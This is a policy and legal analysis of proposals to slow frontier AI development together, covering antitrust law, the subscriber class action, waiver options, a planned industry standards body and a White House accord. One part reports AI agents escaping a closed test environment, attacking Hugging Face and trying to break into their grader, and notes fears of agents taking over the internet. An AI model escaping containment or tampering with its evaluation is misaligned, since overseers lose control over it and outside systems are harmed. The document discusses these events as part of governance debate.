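None of the car makers agreed to sell fewer cars. In the smog and diesel cases, the companies restrained pollution control, which the public wanted more of. A pacing agreement would restrain AI capability, and its supporters believe that slower growth in capability would itself protect the public. The penalties in those two cases therefore do not show that slowing AI would be harmful. The California agreement does not show that slowing AI would be lawful either, because a promise to build cleaner cars restricts output much less directly than a promise to delay a product.

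Some of the signs in the table are also misleading for AI agreements. A common timetable was the main evidence of harm in the smog case, but a coordinated pause needs one. For AI, it is more useful to ask whether individual members may add safeguards, stay paused longer than the others, publish safety findings and warn regulators. Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, for example, would stop developers from publishing research related to a dangerous model. If that included research on how to make the model safe, the pause would limit progress on safety as well as capability.

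The line between the two is hard to draw, because researchers sometimes need a more capable model to study a danger that weaker models do not have. Anyone with the right instrument can test a car's exhaust, but no comparable test shows how much safer an AI system has become during a slowdown. Developers that slow down together may also save a great deal on computing power, just as the car makers saved on valves and tanks. They would have a better claim to be acting for the public if they committed in advance to specific safety work during the slowdown and let outsiders check that they had done it.

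## The September 2026 call to slow down, and the lawsuit against it

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers slow down together, and the heads of three competing companies publicly agreed with him within hours. Six days later, subscribers sued all four companies, claiming they had made an illegal agreement. Until then, antitrust objections to a joint slowdown had concerned hypothetical agreements.

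### From a conditional offer to a plan

Amodei's proposal followed two others that summer. In June, Anthropic's in-house research body, the Anthropic Institute, published the company's conditional offer to slow or pause. In July, the employees addressed their statement to the government. IFP, a think tank, says that over 1,300 people signed it and that they wanted the United States to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

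In September, Amodei argued that the slowdown should start immediately. He wrote that since about the summer, AI systems had greatly sped up the work of building their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited a July incident in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

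He thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two, because current models misbehave in ways worth studying. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

The plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. According to Holland & Knight, the second step could limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software unaided at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued.

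| Part of the plan | What one company can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Admit them, as Anthropic promised to do | A law, to reach companies that refuse |
| Common safety standards | Publish its own | Agreement among rivals, or a regulator |
| Limits on computing power, training runs or AI-led research | Limit itself | Agreement among rivals with government support, or a law |
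| Coordination with authoritarian states | Very little | Governments |

The limits on inputs would be difficult to write. A company could stay under a cap on computing power and still progress rapidly with better algorithms, and a cap on the use of AI in research would require defining and measuring that use. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei concedes such limits may be "gameable". He also proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear missiles. The newspaper objects that missiles could be counted by satellite, whereas a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

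This objection is weaker for a company that admits inspectors, because they could read its training records and see what its AI systems are working on. The limits in the second step therefore depend heavily on the evaluators in the first.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with lasting access to a company's systems and staff, similar to an employee's. Amodei suggests METR, the AI evaluation institute, as one candidate. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to check the company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts".

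This step needs no agreement among competitors, so it carries little antitrust risk. Anthropic committed to it on its own, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator that worked inside several companies would still have to keep each company's release plans secret from the others. If it shared them, it could become the go-between for the kind of collusion that courts have inferred in other industries.

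Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In the payoff model from the first section, evaluators raise p, the chance of detecting a breach, but leave the fine F unchanged. With no fine, better detection does not change the payoff for racing in a single round. With a fine of 4, raising the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the expected penalty from 0.8 to 3.2, which is more than the 2 a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. Evaluators are therefore much more useful when a law or a pact penalizes the breaches they find.

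The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that figure is right, Accenture would have a strong reason to please Anthropic. Financial ties do not show that an evaluator's findings are wrong, but they are a good reason for someone other than the AI company to choose the evaluator, pay it, and decide what it may publish.

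### The class action

The subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which some reports still call xAI, on 18 September in the federal district court for Northern California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paid subscribers to those services in the United States. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California.

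The plaintiffs allege that the companies made the agreement largely in public on 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded in agreement. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports that the complaint says the coordination began to take shape months earlier. The complaint cites the July statement, in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged the pressure against slowing down alone.

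The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will get less for their money. They argue that an agreement among the main rivals that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" is anticompetitive. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their theory also would not cover a company that slowed down on its own, since that requires no agreement.

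The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, is at least as alarmed about AI as the companies are. He said AI could "kill us all" if the public lets profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements. The two sides therefore disagree more about who may decide to slow AI down than about whether it is dangerous.

So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI asked to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and tried to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the claims. By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the companies had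 made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be unlawful.

### Whether public support is an agreement

The plaintiffs need to show that the four companies committed to a common course. Their best evidence is that competitors responded to a specific proposal on the day it appeared, and that the proposal concerned how fast they would improve their products. The July statement also gives the companies a motive, since each had a reason to want assurance from the others before slowing down.

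The executives' actual replies are more helpful to the companies. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that the rivals endorsed "variations" of it. None of the replies quoted in these reports sets a limit on training, a starting date or a condition for stopping, so it is hard to say what a company would have to do to break the alleged agreement.

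Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. He probably would not have asked for permission if the companies had already made an agreement. The plaintiffs may respond by citing Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. But he was talking about starting work to give the public confidence in AI safety, much of which OpenAI can do alone.

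Making an agreement in public doesn't make it legal. In 2016, a federal judge in Washington let a class action against four large airlines proceed. Passengers alleged that the airlines had agreed to limit the seats they offered, and relied partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". Two of the airlines later settled while denying wrongdoing. The passengers could also point to what the airlines did after the executives spoke, but the AI subscribers sued within a week, leaving little time for similar evidence to emerge.

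The companies' later conduct could therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, weeks before Amodei's essay. It announced another pause in late September, after its agents again escaped from a closed environment. The company's own safety problems are an obvious explanation for both pauses. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if Google and SpaceXAI delayed their models at the same time without a similar reason, or if the companies' private messages contained promises to each other.

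To recover damages, the subscribers must also show that they lost something. A slowdown that has not yet delayed a product has probably not caused them a loss. But federal law lets private plaintiffs ask a court to prohibit an agreement that threatens to harm them, so the case would not end just because they have lost nothing so far.

The Federal Trade Commission could act on weaker evidence, because its statute allows it to challenge an invitation to collude that nobody has accepted. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war. Valassis settled. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under that statute, so the AI subscribers need to prove an actual agreement. The public statements alone look too vague to prove one, though plausibly alleging one may be enough to get the case past its first stage.

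### The request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wrote that it would help if the U.S. government mediated discussions between the companies or "at least" enabled them. Officials would not need to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller describes this as a request to let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The companies later sought a broader exemption from Congress and federal regulators that would have let them slow down together.

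A waiver for conversations would let companies compare dangerous test results or work out a sensible limit, but it would not necessarily let them promise each other to observe that limit. Officials who grant one should say clearly whether it covers such promises, because companies that discuss a limit in detail and then all adopt it will find it hard to prove that they never agreed to.

The companies have good reasons to want legal certainty. Amodei's essay drew a lawsuit in six days, and a losing defendant could owe three times the subscribers' losses. But an antitrust exemption would remove only some of the legal risk. Holland & Knight lists other risks in a pacing agreement, including the exposure of trade secrets, state laws on frontier AI, and directors' duties to shareholders. A director who agreed to a long delay might have to explain how it served shareholders' interests.

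Opponents doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, though it also proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would produce a cartel that greatly benefits Anthropic. The Trump administration called the exemption bid "moat-digging" (investors call whatever protects a company from competition a moat). The president had earlier called fears about AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

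Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and so does not trust the industry to police itself. He notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leader has an interest in an agreement that preserves everyone's position. But an agreement that limited only its members' own work would give outsiders a chance to catch up. The cartel objection is stronger against an exemption that also let members decide who could buy advanced chips, use a shared safety certificate or join the talks.

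Amodei wrote that the most effective way to pace AI is regulation covering every American frontier company, because it reaches those unwilling to cooperate. He wanted companies to set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route" because laws take time. By his account, a private pact is a stopgap, and the government could hold the companies to that by giving any waiver a short expiry date, requiring them to publish what they agree to, and ending the waiver once a law covers the same ground.

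### The tools available

American law already offers several kinds of clearance. They differ in which activities they cover and in whose lawsuits they block.

| Tool | What it covers | Protection from federal enforcers | Protection from states and private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A plan submitted to the Justice Department | Strong in practice, though the department can change its mind | None |
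| The 2014 cybersecurity statement | Sharing technical information about cyber threats | An indication that both agencies are unlikely to object | None |
| New agency guidance | Whatever the agencies choose to describe | An indication of how they will enforce the law | None, though a court may find it persuasive |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, some joint production and standard-setting | The rule of reason | The rule of reason, and no triple damages if the project is notified |
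| Defense Production Act voluntary agreement | Actions within an agreement the government has approved | A defence to civil and criminal antitrust cases | The same defence |
| New statute | Whatever Congress decides | As much as Congress grants | As much as Congress grants, including against state law |

A business review letter is the simplest option. Companies describe what they intend to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently plans to challenge the proposal. This could suit a joint programme of safety tests. But the department reviews only proposed conduct, so a letter could not approve an agreement the companies had already made in September. A letter also could not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

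The 2014 statement gives the same kind of assurance for a whole class of conduct. In it, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. AI developers could rely on the statement with some confidence to warn each other about an attack by escaped agents, but not to agree on a release date. In 2015, Congress added an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange this information. Guidance followed soon after by a statute is a possible model for safety discussions among AI developers.

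New guidance could extend the 2014 approach to dangerous-capability tests, safety methods and accounts of accidents. It would fill a gap left in December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Guidance is quicker to issue than legislation is to pass, and it would reassure cautious company lawyers, but a later administration could withdraw it just as easily.

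Unlike those three tools, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act also protects companies against private plaintiffs. Companies that notify the government of a joint project in time are liable only for the actual losses they cause, plus interest and legal costs. If a joint safety project unlawfully cost subscribers $120 million, the companies would owe about that much instead of $360 million. Holland & Knight calls this only partial protection, and the protection probably would not cover the slowdown promise itself.

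A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act offers much more protection from antitrust claims. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. Companies can then draw up an agreement under official supervision, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve its purpose. Members who follow the approved terms can use the Act as a defence against antitrust claims by federal officials, states or private plaintiffs. They lose that defence if they acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

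The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. The aim was to get more equipment to hospitals, so using the power for an agreement to slow AI production would be unusual. The companies could argue that a slowdown protects critical infrastructure from attack, which the Act counts as part of national defence. They would still need the support of the president, who has dismissed fears about AI.

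A new statute could provide the most certainty. Congress could allow companies to discuss safety tests or enforce a joint pause, and exempt them from federal, state and private claims for doing so. But a majority in Congress would have to pass either this exemption or a statute imposing the pause directly, and the direct pause would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement. An exemption makes more sense when legislators agree that companies should cooperate but don't yet know what limit to write into law.

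The companies could therefore begin most of the useful cooperation short of a slowdown under agency guidance and the research Act. Only the Defense Production Act or a new statute would protect a binding limit on the pace of development from private plaintiffs, and both require political support that the companies did not have in September.

### What Anthropic did without a waiver

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moved the emphasis from agreement among companies to law. It proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. It also reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

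Anthropic took two further steps alone. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the legal waiting period to be 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait could make a large difference. If a company puts a new model to work in its research every 120 days, and the wait adds its full length to each cycle, a 14-day wait would reduce the rate of new models by about 10 per cent, a 60-day wait by a third, and a 90-day wait by 43 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic has adopted the wait that slows it least while asking for a law that would slow every company more. This is consistent with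 its position that it would slow down further if its rivals had to do the same.

Amodei also argues that Anthropic can pull the industry towards safer practices by setting an example, and that this works best when the company is in the lead. He acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic could set the same example from second place, as Amodei partly concedes, and that its pursuit of the lead pushes others to race harder. Who is right depends on how much influence a company would lose by falling back. Amodei's evidence is that competitors take more interest in a safety practice when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. This is some evidence that an example can spread, but it doesn't show that the company has to be in the lead to set one.

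Restraint did not obviously frighten investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public by November, and Parekh reports that their price rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have thought a 14-day wait too short to matter or noticed that Anthropic can shorten the wait again without anyone's permission.

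## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While Anthropic was seeking a waiver, it was working with Google and OpenAI on a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies originally wanted a federal agency to supervise it, but went ahead without one when the White House could not settle on a plan.

### From a supervised body to a private one

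Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of its funding. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights.

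Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, to be tested for dangerous capabilities and signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if necessary. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

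Hassabis's rivals wanted different institutions. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator that could, from its first day, block a release. Altman wanted an American-led international forum based on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's plan needed less government power at the outset than Amodei's, which may be why it quickly gained support in an administration that opposed licensing. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports praise for the plan from Altman, Musk, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks.

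Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body reporting to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried the story, says AI companies had complained about improvised government intervention. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had changed one of its own at the government's request.

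The plan ran into opposition in August. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* cites a Politico report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised concerns about it in a call with Trump. Zuckerberg argued publicly that delaying a model by even a month would endanger America's lead over China. Sacks now preferred a voluntary scheme like the film industry's ratings, which he credited with forestalling more intrusive government action.

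A draft executive order for the supervised body then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it failed to win enough support within the administration. 李's fuller account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

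An earlier order on AI disclaimed any mandatory authority, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), but it too ran into trouble in May after a few last-minute phone calls. The White House released a version of that order on 2 June.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies had first asked for oversight, which is some evidence that they were not simply trying to avoid it.

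### Planned functions and open questions

By late September, according to 李, the working group envisioned a body that would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. The body would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, many of which are vague.

The authority's reported functions do not include the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis had suggested. Leaving it out reduces the antitrust risk, and the companies had little prospect of an exemption. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of their request for one.

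The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group had not settled the membership rules either, but it expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round. Their models could come under the standards later if they reached the threshold. Stan notes that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

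The working group was also discussing candidates to run the body, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. It had not yet approached some of the candidates. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but METR might need the body's certificate to audit companies, and OpenAI would be subject to the body's standards. Barnes and Christiano would have to stay out of decisions about their own organisations.

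In early December 2026 the Standards Authority was still a plan. A repost claimed that it had formally launched in early October, but no company or major news organisation had confirmed this. It was also unclear how the body would fit with the White House accord of 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. Congress had not provided a supervisor either. Tam wrote in *United States* in late November that several bipartisan bills would require independent audits and incident reporting, but that none had become law.

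### How FINRA works

FINRA's legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938. Congress had put the stock exchanges under the SEC four years earlier, but thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges. The Act let these dealers form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

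Membership was originally voluntary, but the Act gave dealers a strong reason to join. It allowed the association to forbid members from giving non-members the discounts they gave each other. Without a statute authorizing it, such an agreement among competitors could have broken antitrust law. Hassabis expects compulsory testing to follow "quickly" once voluntary testing works, but the brokers' association operated for 44 years before Congress, in 1983, required nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. Congress may have felt little urgency because the discount had already attracted so many dealers.

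FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms, and its members' fees fund its work. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes how it writes and enforces rules, monitors trading, licenses the people who sell securities and resolves disputes. The SEC can approve, edit or veto FINRA's rules, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and can revoke FINRA's registration.

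If FINRA's staff believe a firm has cheated its customers, they bring a complaint before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can reduce or cancel the penalty but cannot increase it. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion generally ends a firm's business with the public. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, since a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised.

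Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. Kahn also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't a neutral judge.

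According to The Next Web, Politico observed that FINRA has little involvement in approving new investment products. The AI body's most important proposed job is to examine new products before release, so FINRA is a more useful example for disciplining members than for testing models.

### What a contract can replace

The companies can reproduce some of FINRA's powers by signing a membership contract, but others depend on law.

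| Power | FINRA | Standards Authority as reported | Can a contract create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules | Yes, with SEC oversight | Planned | Yes, for members |
| Make firms join | Federal law requires it of nearly all brokers | Membership undecided | No |
| Inspect members | Yes | Undecided whether it tests models | Yes, for members |
| Fine or expel members | Yes, and expulsion usually ends a firm's public business | Not set out | Yes, but a former member can keep selling models |
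| Certify professionals | Yes, people who sell securities | Planned for auditors | Yes, but only members have to use them |
| Appeal to a public body | The SEC, then a federal court | None reported | No, though it can offer arbitration |
| Antitrust protection | For much of what the SEC supervises | None reported | No |

A member's right to resign limits every contractual penalty. The companies could partly solve this if each deposited money that it would forfeit after a serious breach, even if it then resigned. Suppose a company gains 2 by skipping a safeguard while its rivals keep theirs, as in the first section's prisoner's dilemma, and auditors detect half of all breaches. A deposit of 4 would make the expected loss equal to the gain, and anything larger would deter the breach. But American courts may refuse to enforce a forfeiture they regard as a punishment rather than a reasonable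 estimate of the harm, which would limit the size of the deposit.

Pressure on non-members would be riskier. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to non-member dealers in Dallas, without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law. It added that the order would have been illegal per se if the exchange had no legal duty to police its members. The Standards Authority would have no such duty, so it would be unwise to ask cloud providers or customers to refuse to deal with a developer that lacked its certificate.

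Making testing compulsory would require a new law. Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency explicitly authorised by statute to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but that authority concerns the securities business. An executive order alone probably could not have made AI developers join. A law that made the tests a condition of selling in the United States would also cover foreign developers who want American customers, which the founders' contract could not do.

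### Reasons to start with a private body

Most of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. An industry-funded body could pay enough to hire some of them and buy the computing power that large tests need. A government agency with an ordinary budget would struggle to do either.

The authority could also revise its rules faster than a federal agency could. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes too quickly for federal rulemaking, and tentatively supports the idea for that reason. A year earlier, the same outlet had published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies on the grounds that they are opaque and unaccountable. Full SEC-style supervision could slow rule changes, but a law could let the body update technical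 tests freely and require approval only for changes to its powers or its definition of a frontier model.

The best argument for the Authority is that legislators could later adopt an institution that already works. Experience with its incident-reporting rules would show which events developers can reliably detect, and its certified auditors would have experience by the time a law required them. Congress did something similar for brokers in 1983.

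But the new body could also reduce the pressure for a law, as Sacks believes the film ratings did. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but argues that it cannot substitute for the rest. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. The founders could put such a roadmap in the charter, with a date on which the body would dissolve unless a public agency had taken over its supervision. They could also commit to supporting a specific bill that would give an agency that role.

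### Who defines the frontier, who pays and who hears appeals

Competitors worry most about the founders' power to define a frontier model. A low threshold would impose costs on smaller rivals, and a high one could exempt a founder's own dangerous model from review. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a competitive interest too, but an independent definition would still answer his complaint. The body could let people with no financial stake in any developer set the thresholds, and publish those thresholds with the evidence for them.

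FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that even an independent board's priorities can move away from the public's as its members' conflicts of interest change. It compares industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, a system that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes separating the work of defining safety, building test equipment and evaluating models. Only neutral funders would pay for the definitions, while AI companies could pay for the shared equipment. This would keep most of the benefit of industry money, since computing power is expensive and writing standards is relatively cheap.

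Smaller companies would still have to pay for compliance. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million per model, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on each model, and one with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most startups but not a small company that builds an unusually capable model. The body could charge fees in proportion to revenue and provide its testing tools free. It could also let non-members use the standards and seek certification on the same terms as members, so that companies would not have to join a body run by their competitors.

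The lack of a public appeal is the hardest objection for a private body to answer. Independent arbitrators could hear a developer's complaint that the body had treated its model unfairly, and could publish their reasons. They would do less for people who thought the body had approved a dangerous model, because those people would not be parties to the contract. The body could invite public comments on draft standards and let outsiders request a review, but it would still decide how to respond.

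Publishing everything would not be safe either. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some test results would be national security secrets, and that a body with early access to every leading model would attract spies. Someone outside the industry therefore needs clearance to see the secret results and the power to overturn decisions based on them. A private charter could give a public official access, but authority over developers that had not agreed to the charter would require a law.

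## The White House accord and the Paris call

The Standards Authority's founders had to proceed without a government supervisor, but governments did sign two other sets of company promises that autumn. President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Six states and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither document is a law, and neither limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it.

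### The text of the accord

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 White House commitments, are not on the list.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". Some resemble the 2023 promises that Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) summarises.

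| Measure in the accord | Closest earlier promise or practice | What the accord adds |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Testing before release, promised by all but xAI in 2023 | Monitoring during training, and the clause on hacking |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | An officer responsible for the safety policy at Anthropic | The same kind of check at all six companies |
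| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Embedded evaluators, promised by Anthropic and OpenAI on 12 September | A weaker form of outside review at the other four |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed | A board safety committee at OpenAI since 2024 | A named group of directors responsible at each company |

The accord probably changes most for Meta and xAI, which had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. It changes little for Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips, because the controls apply to models. Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang both signed the accord, though they had opposed a supervised standards body in the summer. Either the White House can bring in reluctant companies, or the accord requires too little for them to refuse.

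The accord's wording on audits suggests that it asks too little of companies. The outside auditor must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer cuts its AI agents off from the internet only during office hours. An auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, even though an agent could still escape at night. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so customers could not easily compare one company's audit with another's. None of the four measures requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

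The accord also does not say when a company should stop developing or deploying a model. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies at least promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

In one clause, the companies acknowledge that, as the technology evolves, "it may make sense" to write the measures into laws or regulations. This does not commit any signatory to support a bill. But the companies also declared the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law requires them. A signatory that later told Congress compulsory audits were unnecessary would have to explain how that position fits with this declaration.

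Early commentators mostly saw the accord as an alternative to regulation. The Western Journal introduced it as an attempt to avoid regulation's "heavy hand". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) largely approved of the accord and wrote that it charts a path toward self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

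### Whether the meetings clause protects the companies

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Four of them were already defending the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down, and the clause might seem to justify their talking to each other.

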